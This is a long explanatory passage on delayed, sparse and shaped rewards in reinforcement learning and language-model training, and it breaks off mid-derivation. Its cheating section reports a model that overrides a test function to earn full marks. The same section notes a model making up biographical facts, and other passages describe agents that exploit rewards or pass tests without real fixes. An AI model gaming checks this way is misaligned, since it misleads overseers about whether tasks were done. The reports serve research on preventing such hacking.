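A fixed delay in reward hurts an agent only while it is learning. The simplest example is a bandit, a problem in which the learner chooses repeatedly among several slot machines and learns which pays best. If results come 50 pulls late, it makes its first 50 pulls without feedback. According to the dissertation, when each machine's payouts follow fixed odds, the delay adds a roughly fixed amount to the learner's total loss however long it plays. Delay does more damage when an opponent sets the payouts to thwart the learner, because it then multiplies the loss.

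This assumes that each late reward comes with a label showing which action earned it. Without labels, the learner also has a credit assignment problem, because it has to work out which of its earlier actions earned each reward. One remedy the dissertation describes is to pull the same machine many times in a row, so that most of the rewards arriving come from it.

In longer tasks, an action changes the agent's situation as well as earning reward, so the agent has to estimate how good each situation is. There are two standard ways to do this. For example, an agent might walk through ten states in order and receive a single reward of 1 after the tenth. Without discounting, the true value of every state is 1, and the agent's estimates all start at 0.

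Bootstrapping adjusts each state's estimate towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state. In a chain of ten states with a single reward of 1 at the end, suppose every estimate starts at 0 and each adjustment closes a tenth of the gap. In the first episode only state ten's estimate changes, from 0 to 0.1, because the other states receive no reward and the next state's estimate is still 0. In the second episode state nine rises to 0.01. State one does not change until the tenth episode, when it rises to one ten-billionth. State ten gets halfway to its true value in seven episodes, while state one needs about 97. In a chain of a hundred states, state one would need about a thousand.

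Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) derive in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct an error grows exponentially with the delay. In the chain above, the time to get halfway grows only in proportion to the delay, although the first trace of the reward to reach state one shrinks tenfold with each extra state.

Alternatively, the agent can wait until the episode ends and adjust each state's estimated value towards the return that actually followed it. All ten estimates then reach 0.1 in the first episode and pass the halfway mark in the seventh, however long the chain is.

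Learning from full returns is noisy. Suppose that each step of a hundred-step chain adds a random reward of +1 or −1, independent of the agent's choices. The return from the first step then has a standard deviation of 10. If two possible first actions differ by 1 in their average return, the agent must try each about 800 times before the gap is twice its standard error. With bootstrapping, once the value estimates for later steps are accurate, each sample contains only one step's noise, and about eight tries of each action are enough.

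Bootstrapping also relies on each state containing everything that matters for later reward. If the agent picks up a key at step three but later states don't show that it has the key, the value estimates for those states are the same with or without it, and the reward for opening a door at step fifty cannot be traced back to picking up the key. *Off policy RL with Delayed Rewards* (2022) treats this as the central difficulty of delayed rewards, proposes a new way to estimate value in such environments, and proves that it converges.

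Many methods combine bootstrapping with whole-episode returns. GRPO uses only the score at the end, so training a language model with it avoids the slow spread of reward information from later steps to earlier ones, but the returns are noisy.

### Paying each step for the change it made

RUDDER tries to escape both problems by moving the reward to the step that earned it.

The agent first plays complete episodes. A recurrent network then learns to predict the final return from the sequence of states and actions, and it makes a prediction at every step from what has happened so far. Each step's new reward is the change in the prediction:

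$$r'_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$ and $g_0$ is zero. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, the trainer adds the difference as a final reward.

In the key-and-door example, the original reward is 1 for opening the door at step fifty. If the prediction is 0.2 after the first step, rises to 0.9 when the agent picks up the key at step three, and reaches 1 when the door opens, the agent instead receives 0.2 at step one, 0.7 at step three, 0.1 at step fifty and nothing at the other steps. If it had walked past the key and the prediction had dropped to 0, it would have received −0.2 at that step.

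The new rewards always add up to the original return, because the intermediate predictions cancel. Every policy therefore has the same average return as before, and the best policy stays the best even if the predictions are poor.

Accurate predictions speed up learning. A perfect prediction already includes everything the agent can expect to happen, so later changes to it average out to zero. The agent can then judge an action by averaging its immediate reward, without estimating future rewards. This holds only for the policy that produced the episodes, so the network has to keep learning as the policy changes.

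The network also has to credit the right step. If later screens show the agent carrying the key, the network can predict the return from those screens and give no credit for picking up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore feed it mainly the differences between consecutive states. They also chose a recurrent network because its memory changes little when nothing important happens. A network that made a fresh prediction from each state would produce small errors at every step, and each error would become a false reward.

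RUDDER was tested first on small artificial tasks. In one, an agent on a grid could defuse a bomb for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end of the episode, but every move towards the bomb brought a small penalty and every move away a small reward. RUDDER needed fewer episodes to learn than methods using bootstrapping or whole-episode returns at every delay tested, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

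RUDDER's advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, with and without it. PPO with RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and had the higher final score in 29, a split that chance could easily produce. The clearest gains came in four games they had chosen for their late rewards, such as Bowling, where the network assigned reward to the movements that steered the ball into the pins. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, because training the extra network takes time, and that it struggles with very long sequences.

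Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, later sped up a method that looks for a reward for each step so that the rewards sum to the episode's return. Checking the sum means running the network on every step, which is slow for long episodes. They instead estimate it from a random sample of steps and scale up, so with 50 steps out of 1,000, each counts twenty times. With only one step sampled, the method reduces to a much cruder one that divides the return equally among all steps and gives each state-action pair its average share across episodes.

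This approach did substantially better than earlier methods on simulated robots that received one reward at the end of each episode. It suits tasks whose result is a running total, such as the distance a robot covers. It is less suited to tasks that one mistake can ruin, because the harm from the mistake depends on everything else the agent did.

Some recent work on language-model agents uses reruns instead of a prediction. The trainer restores a saved point in the middle of an episode, lets the agent continue from there several times, and compares the results. Any differences must come from what the agent did after that point or from chance.

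### Discounting a model's reasoning

Researchers can see the effects of discounting directly in language models, because a model largely controls how long its reward is delayed. The longer it reasons before answering, the later the reward comes.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. They did not discount the smaller reward for correct formatting.

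Their theory says that if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the most accurate one available and, among equally accurate policies, the one with the shortest successful answers. For a policy that is right with probability $p$ after an average of $L$ tokens, the discounted return is roughly

$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

Suppose that one policy is right 64% of the time with 500 tokens and another is right 62% of the time with 250. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9999, their expected discounted rewards are 0.609 and 0.605, so training would slightly favour the more accurate policy. With a $\gamma$ of 0.999, they are 0.39 and 0.48, so training would favour the less accurate one. Each additional token reduces the reward for a correct answer by about a ten-thousandth in the first case and a thousandth in the second.

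They trained four open models with GRPO, with and without the discount, and tested them on mathematics problems. Some of the results were:

| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted → discounted | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH (competition problems) | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 |
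| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 (competition) | 14.0% → 19.3% | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 |

The answers got shorter in every case, usually with little change in accuracy. The larger accuracy gains are less certain than they look. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain amounts to fewer than two more solved.

Equal accuracy was also partly a result of tuning. Ayoub and colleagues tried several discount factors and picked the one that gave the shortest answers while keeping accuracy on the training problems at least as high as without discounting. When they lowered the factor further for a smaller model, its answers kept getting shorter and its accuracy could fall. They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. When they discounted the whole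 response instead of just the reasoning, the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

The experiment compares the same models on the same problems, so the shorter answers come from the discount, not from a difference in difficulty. It shows that a model will shorten a delay it controls when the delay reduces its reward. The grader scored the answer at the end in both conditions, so the experiment is not evidence that late rewards are harder to learn from.

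### Consequences that arrive weeks later

An agent that runs a business for months faces another kind of delay, because its early decisions change what happens to it later. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026) puts language models in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning the model starts a new conversation and can learn about earlier days only from its own notes and the business records. It orders stock and decides whether to cover any shortage with emergency purchases, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

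Six businesses each ran under three conditions that looked identical on the first day. In the normal condition, short deliveries did not drive customers away. In the customer-loss condition, restaurants and caterers responded to short deliveries by ordering less, and three weeks of deliveries that were 10% short reduced a customer's orders by about two thirds. The supplier-shock condition added a cheap supplier that became unreliable from day 21.

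Of 16 models, only three made more money on average than a fixed buying rule that kept no notes and never adapted. The rule made $6,412 a quarter, compared with $7,749 for the best model, GPT-6 Astra, and $10,795 for a scripted policy based on expert practice.

Bansal and colleagues then checked nine of the models in the 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortages. In 21% of those quarters, the models wrote that their own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders. They both wrote this and protected all six customers within three days in only 4% of the quarters.

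In the matched quarters, there was little evidence that the models responded to the delayed penalty in particular. Between day 14 and day 88, the share of orders they protected rose by only 1.5 percentage points more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, and no single model showed a clear difference. Two models were already protecting nearly all orders by day 14, so they had little room to improve.

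It is harder to say how much of the failure was due to the delay. The reactive customers added a cost that was both new and delayed, and no condition had them cut their orders the next morning. Comparing fast and slow reactions of the same size would isolate the effect of the delay. Some failures also had little to do with the delay. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down its own demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that forecast, and such shortages showed up within days.

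Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the simulator. They took recorded games by stronger models, restored one to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen finish the quarter four times from there. A continuation scored 1 if it made more profit than the recorded game and 0 if it did not or if it crashed. This left 5 to 30 days between a decision and its reward, and events before the restored morning did not affect the comparison because both games shared them. The profit calculation subtracted an estimate of the orders that unhappy customers would withhold over the following 28 days, so the model could not gain by neglecting customers near the end.

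Rewarding the dollar profit directly worked less well. After four updates, only 69% of continuations ran to completion, compared with 94% under the win-or-lose score. A crash counted as a loss of $65,000, so even a poor continuation looked excellent next to one crashed attempt, and training reinforced it. Bansal and colleagues offer this only as a plausible explanation, because the two training recipes also differed in other ways.

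The trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter on a business it had not seen in training, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The model's behaviour changed more clearly. It withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times a quarter, down from 5.8 before training, although it mentioned the effects of empty shelves in its reasoning about as often.

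Both versions had instructions to protect every customer from the first day, a rule the researchers had worked out from earlier records. The training therefore made the model better at sticking to a policy whose benefits come late, but the researchers had already traced the late losses to their cause.

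## Frequent and sparse rewards

The frequency of a reward is the share of steps, or of whole attempts, that bring an informative reward, meaning one that depends on how well the agent did. A fixed reward of 0.1 at every step would not count, because it would teach the agent nothing except perhaps to take more steps.

The frequency and delay of rewards can vary independently. The coding agent's single reward is both sparse and delayed, coming seven steps after its decisive edit. If the tests ran only once, right after that edit, the reward would be just as sparse but immediate. If they ran after every step and each result reached the trainer two steps later, the rewards would be frequent but delayed.

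The share of attempts that earn a reward matters as much as the share of steps that do. An agent that fixes the bug once in 200 attempts gets a score every time, but 199 of those scores are zero. If GRPO compares eight attempts at a time, about 96% of the groups contain no success, and the agent learns nothing from them.

### What each choice risks

Sparse rewards fail when the agent almost never succeeds by accident. In DoorKey, a small grid game, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and only reaching the goal brings a reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on an eight-by-eight version for 3,000 episodes, and by the end the agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes. They then had a language model write extra rewards for progress along the way and revise them after short trial runs. With the revised rewards, agents succeeded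 97.6% of the time.

Extra rewards can also do harm, especially where the sparse reward was already enough. On a five-by-five DoorKey, agents given only the sparse reward reached 99.8% success, while agents given the language model's first draft of extra rewards averaged 85.3%, with large differences between runs. On a game about avoiding lava, the first draft cut success from 64.4% to 38.2%. One common fault in these drafts was "reward flooding", in which the agent piles up extra reward without finishing the task. For example, if picking up the key earns 0.2 and reaching the goal earns 1, an agent that drops the key and picks it up again five times earns as much as one that reaches the goal. Taking away the 0.2 when the agent drops the key prevents this.

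A judge that consistently overrates an action creates the same problem. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, trained language models on text games, such as one in which the player searches a house for ingredients and cooks a meal. The games give few points, so the researchers also had the model review each game and mark each of its actions as useful (+1) or not (−1). The model marked checking its inventory, the list of things it was carrying, as useful 81% of the time. After the model was trained on these marks, inventory checks made up 24% of its actions.

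For Llama 3 8B, adding the marks to the game's points raised success on unseen cooking games only from 24.5% to 25.6%. Success reached 28.9% when Yao and colleagues added a reward for accurate marking. This reward was highest when the marks for a game matched the share of points the model had won.

A designer can also make rewards more frequent without adding a new target by splitting up the existing reward, as RUDDER does. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with a reward model, a network that scores a complete answer. The network gives each token a weight while computing the score, and the method divides the score among the tokens in proportion to those weights. If a four-token answer scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the tokens earn 0.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The total is still 2, so the best policy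 does not change. Training became faster and more stable in three experiments. The method helps an agent find out which tokens earned a score, but it would not help an agent whose attempts all score zero, and it does not correct flaws in the original score.

### Scoring steps or outcomes

In language models, this trade-off first appeared as a choice between scoring each step of the reasoning and scoring only the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on school mathematics. In the simplest comparison, the rates of wrong answers were similar, at 22.3% for training on steps and 23.5% for training on outcomes. But among solutions with the right answer, about 12% contained a reasoning mistake when the model had trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best method that used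 step scores. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that a scorer trained on steps beat one trained on outcomes at every amount of data they tried. Using the step-trained scorer to pick the best of many finished solutions gave correct answers to 78% of a sample of competition problems. This result shows how well the scorer judges solutions, not how well a model learns from its scores.

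Since then, researchers have looked for cheaper labels than the 800,000 human judgements that Lightman and colleagues collected. A common method runs the model several times from a given step and counts how many runs reach the right answer, but Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these labels are often worse than human ones. Meanwhile, DeepSeek-R1 popularised training on outcomes that a program can check, such as getting a numerical answer right or passing a set of tests.

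Defenders of checkable outcomes say rewards based on them are harder to game than rewards from a learned model that scores each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this argument and also proposes checking steps with a program, which would give frequent rewards without a learned model to score them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model trained on plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

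The textbook also gives a common formula for a step reward, the logarithm of the scorer's estimated probability that the step is correct. This is never above zero, so an extra step can never raise the total. Ten steps rated 90% likely to be correct add up to −1.05, and five rated 85% add up to −0.81. If the scorer is accurate, the shorter solution deserves its higher total because it is more likely to be free of mistakes. But a model could also raise its total by combining two steps into one, if the scorer does not rate the combined step low enough.

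Outcome checks can be exploited too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a search for loopholes in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark. The researchers had language models try to write changes that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. A sparse reward gives an agent fewer checks to exploit, but a stronger agent may still find a way around the one that remains.

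### Learning something the model almost never does

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared sparse and frequent rewards while controlling how often the model succeeded at the start. In one task, the model had to produce an exact film quotation about a box of chocolates. The sparse reward rewarded only the exact words. The more frequent reward used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's text into the quotation, so a near miss scored higher than nonsense. This reward still arrived only at the end of the answer, but a larger share of attempts gave the model useful feedback.

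In the other task, the model had to solve a single problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition: how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$? The sparse reward was given for the right answer, 117. The step-scored reward came from a second language model, which gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, with more credit for later ones. The problem suits step scoring because it can be solved in stages. The expression factors into $(4x - 3y)(3x + 2y)$, one factor gives 51 pairs and the other 67, and both include (0, 0), so the total is 117.

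The table shows how often each model succeeded before and after training.

| Task and model | Before training | Sparse reward | Frequent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | – |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | nearly 50% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, same model after practice on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
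| AIME problem, same model trained to avoid the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sparse reward worked well when the model already succeeded often enough. Qwen2-7B made no progress on the quotation for about 40 updates and then learned it almost perfectly. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation before or after training. For the models in between, frequent rewards made a large difference. Even the model trained to avoid the answer earned increasing partial credit under the step-scored reward, though it never reached 117.

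A model that had practised the quotation beforehand learned to reproduce it word for word less often with edit distance than with the sparse reward. Clay and colleagues suggest that a near-copy earned so much of the reward that the model gained little by getting the last words right.

The AIME result is close to a best case for step scoring, because the researchers built the scorer around the solution to one known problem and tested the model on the same problem it had trained on. It shows that accurate credit for intermediate steps can teach a model something it almost never did before. A trainer with thousands of problems would have to write such a scorer for each one or rely on a general scorer that makes mistakes.

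### Does frequent reward prevent cheating?

Some researchers expect frequent rewards to reduce cheating, because an agent that earns credit for honest progress has less need to cheat. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this idea in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a study mostly about monitors that penalise or screen out suspected cheating.

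Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming exercises. An answer earned 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for being valid Python. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer. If the model's own code contained a function with that name, it replaced the real one, so a function that did nothing earned full marks. The prompt did not encourage cheating, and the model answered without reasoning first.

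Each run lasted 400 updates, and each update used 16 problems with 16 answers apiece. Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. They counted a run as hacking if answers exploiting the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the model's answers collapsed into near-total failure. All ten ordinary runs met one of these criteria.

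In the part-credit version, an answer earned 3 points multiplied by the share of tests it passed. The model found the loophole about as early as it did without part credit. It took slightly longer to start using the loophole regularly, but the delay was not statistically significant, and hacking ended at almost the same level. Two part-credit runs, one of them in a version of the task without the loophole, collapsed into answers so long that they hit the length limit.

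Easier problems had a larger effect. Before training, the model solved 20% of the standard problems and 49% of the problems in an easier set. With the ordinary pass-or-fail reward, six of ten runs hacked on the easier set, compared with all ten on the standard set, and hacking took hold about 70 updates later on average. The difference in the number of hacking runs could be luck, but the delay was highly significant. Extending the easier runs to 800 updates made hardly any difference, so the easier problems did more than postpone the hacking.

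The advantage that GRPO gives to the first hacks explains both results. Suppose that the model writes 16 answers to one problem, all valid Python, and one of them is a hack that earns full marks. How strongly the update reinforces the hack depends on the other 15:

| The other 15 answers | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|
| All fail | 3.87 |
| 3 correct, 12 fail | 1.73 |
| 3 correct, 12 fail but earn part credit (six pass a quarter of the tests, six pass half) | 1.61 |
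| 7 correct, 8 fail | 1.00 |

At the start of training, the model gets about three answers out of 15 correct on the standard problems, and about seven on the easier ones. Each correct answer gets the same advantage as the hack, so the update pushes about three times as hard towards honest solutions as towards the hack on the standard problems, and about seven times as hard on the easier ones. Problems that the model cannot solve at all are the most dangerous, because the hack gets all of the reinforcement.

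Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 hacks had a lower advantage under part credit, which they attribute to the higher average reward. The average cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores. If every failing answer earned the same part credit, the spread would shrink in proportion to the gap between the hack's score and the average, and the hack's advantage would stay at 1.73. Part credit lowers the advantage only to the extent that the failing answers' scores differ, which in this example takes it to 1.61. A drop of that size is consistent with a delay too small to distinguish from chance.

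Frequent reward did not prevent cheating here, nor did it encourage cheating, as someone who thinks sparse rewards are harder to hack might have expected it to. The partial credit came from the same tests that the model could replace, so it neither removed a loophole nor added one. In the text games, however, the model's marks for its own actions acted as a second grader with its own weakness. More frequent reward seems to make cheating easier mainly when it comes from an additional grader that the agent can fool.

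Easier problems make honest reward more frequent without adding a grader. The models trained on them also solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems afterwards. The evidence comes from one small model and mainly from one loophole. In another of the paper's tasks, writing biographies, the model learned to make up facts to seem detailed, and easier subjects made one kind of monitor slightly less protective.

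### Feedback from people

When a person watches an agent and presses a button to praise or scold it, nobody fixes the frequency of the reward in advance. People react late, and they give less feedback as the agent improves.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method for training an agent on a person's feedback. The agent learns to predict what feedback the person would give for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores all later feedback, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone justify this by pointing out that a person who praises a move has already thought about where it leads. Ignoring later feedback also keeps the agent from going round in circles to earn the same praise repeatedly, which agents that try to maximize praise over time sometimes learn to do.

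TAMER handles people's delayed reactions by spreading each piece of feedback over recent steps. In a game in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone assumed that people respond 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the event they are judging, with every delay in that range equally likely. A button press then gives no credit to the latest step, 25% to the step before it, and 37.5% to each of the two before that.

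Knox and Stone designed TAMER to learn nothing when the person gives no feedback, because the person may have looked away or may be satisfied. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would treat silence as a reward of zero, and where it had come to expect praise, the zero would push it away from a good habit. In Knox and Stone's Tetris tests, most of the nine trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think the agent could get any better. By its third game the agent was clearing about 66 lines, far more than other learning methods managed that early, although some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

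Knox and Stone suspected that people also raise their standards as an agent improves, but they did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round it always behaved passably. People rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round was identical for every group, but it earned an average of +9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the passable one and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

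This pattern resembles the advantage. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle action has an advantage of +0.5 for an agent that always picks the worst action and −0.5 for one that always picks the best. As the agent learns to always pick the best action, that action's advantage shrinks to zero, so praise given in proportion to the advantage will decline even if the trainer never tires.

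MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH, which uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage in the policy-gradient formula. Silence counts as zero advantage and changes nothing. To allow for the person's reaction time, COACH applies feedback to what the agent was doing a fixed number of steps earlier, and with decreasing strength to the steps before that. In tests on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, this delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The strength of ordinary praise or scolding halved with every 0.45 seconds further back. For a special reward of +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so a single press could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

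With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours a trainer tried to teach it, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers, and the comparison was informal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks that learned from raw images in the video game Minecraft.

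One robot test shows why fading praise can mislead an agent. The trainer used a rapid burst of praise to teach a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once, it moved forward. TAMER treats praise as a measurement of an action's value, so praising the robot once after the earlier burst lowered the estimated value of staying still below that of moving forward. Under COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

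## Rewards taken back within an episode

The simplest revocable reward gives an agent a reward for progress and takes it back if the agent loses that progress. Without the penalty for losing progress, training can fail. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected rewards on the half of each lap that brought it nearer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

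Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four squares with the goal just past the last one. Every move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. Suppose the trainer adds 3 for every move along the row towards the goal, to speed up learning. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip. With no discounting and no time limit, the agent can always do better by making another round trip before finishing. If the trainer also subtracts 3 for every move back, a round trip gives −2, the same as without the added rewards, and the agent does best to go straight to the goal.

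### Paying for changes in potential

Researchers call the practice of adding rewards to guide learning reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do it without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the trainer adds

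$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Without discounting, this is just the change in potential. It works like height on a hillside: the agent earns by climbing and pays the same amount on the way down, so any route that ends where it began nets nothing.

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

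The potential of every state between the first and last appears twice with the same discount, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel and only those for the first and last states remain. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, the starting state does not depend on the policy, and the end term shrinks to zero if the task goes on forever, the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping then lowers the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly that shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just which one is best.

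With discounting, the extra rewards around a single loop need not add up to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people sometimes miss this when they describe the theorem. For example, designers often set the potential to minus the distance from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stands still ten squares away, at a potential of −10, then earns $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ at every step. The agent gains nothing by standing still, though, because these rewards have a discounted total of 10 if it stays there forever, and an agent that jumped straight to a state with a potential of 0 would collect the same 10 at once.

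Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that any other extra reward for moving between states can change the best policy in some environment, unless it only multiplies all rewards by a positive number. A bonus for picking up a key, with no penalty for dropping it, may do no harm in a particular game, but the designer has to know something about that game to be sure. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes later work. Devlin and Kudenko let the potential change over time in 2012, and Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any extra reward into the potential form in 2015. In 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can still change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the extra rewards to zero by the end of training, so that the agent finishes on the original reward alone.

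The theorem holds for any potential, even a bad one, but a good one speeds up learning. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state. With it, the best action gets an average reward of zero, and every worse action immediately gets a negative one on average. Designers don't know these returns in advance, so they estimate them. Ng and his co-authors tested this on a grid where each move had a reward of -1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Trying to move towards the goal brings the agent 0.8 squares closer on average, which raises the potential by 1 and offsets the reward of -1. RUDDER similarly rewards each step by the change in a predicted return, but its network has to learn the prediction.

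### What the agent still holds when the episode stops

Most training uses episodes that end, and then the end term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ can differ between policies. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible final states. The first has an ordinary reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should finish in the second state, but with shaping it gets $1000\gamma$ in the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ in the second, so it prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

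Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the extra reward on the last move. That fails because the same difference in potential can arise one move earlier. He instead treats the potential as zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. In Klassen's row of squares, a potential of 9 at the goal causes no problem because the agent can finish only there and the example has no discounting.

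This rule takes back all the progress rewards the agent still holds at the end. Suppose a coding agent's potential is the share of failing tests it has fixed, and it has fixed four out of five when it runs out of steps. It has earned 0.8 along the way, and the last step subtracts 0.8. The extra rewards exist only to guide learning, so if the designer thinks four fixed tests are worth something, the ordinary reward should include that value.

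### Taking a reward back late

A designer might leave the discount factor out of the formula, give a reward of 1 when the agent reaches a milestone and subtract 1 when it loses the milestone. If $\gamma$ is 1, this is the same as the formula. If $\gamma$ is lower, the later penalty counts for less than the earlier reward, so an agent that loses the milestone after $k$ steps keeps a net gain of $1 - \gamma^k$.

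| Steps before the trainer takes the reward back | Net gain, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Net gain, $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a milestone and loses it 100 steps later gets a discounted return 0.63 higher than an agent that never reached the milestone. It should therefore prefer gaining and losing the milestone, which accomplishes nothing, to completing a useful task worth 0.6. The net gain is the same as if the agent had received a reward of $1 - \gamma$, or 0.01, for every step that it held the milestone.

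The formula of Ng and his co-authors takes this reward back. The agent gets 0.99 for reaching the milestone, a penalty of 0.01 for each step it holds it, and a penalty of 1 for losing it. If the agent loses the milestone after 100 steps, the holding penalties, discounted to the start, total 0.62 and the final penalty is 0.37, which together cancel the 0.99.

Delayed deductions also fail when the episode ends before they are made. Suppose a trainer takes back each reward after 100 steps, episodes last 150 steps and there is no discounting. The agent loses a reward earned at step 20 but keeps one earned at step 60, so it would do best to delay its progress until the last 100 steps. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode also fixes this problem, because all remaining deductions are then made at the last step.

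### Whether a cancelled reward leaves a trace

For a standard learner, a reward that the trainer pays and properly takes back is almost the same as no reward at all. The clearest proof concerns Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state. After every move it adjusts the estimate $Q(s,a)$ by a fraction of the error

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

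Adding the extra reward to $r$ and regrouping the terms gives

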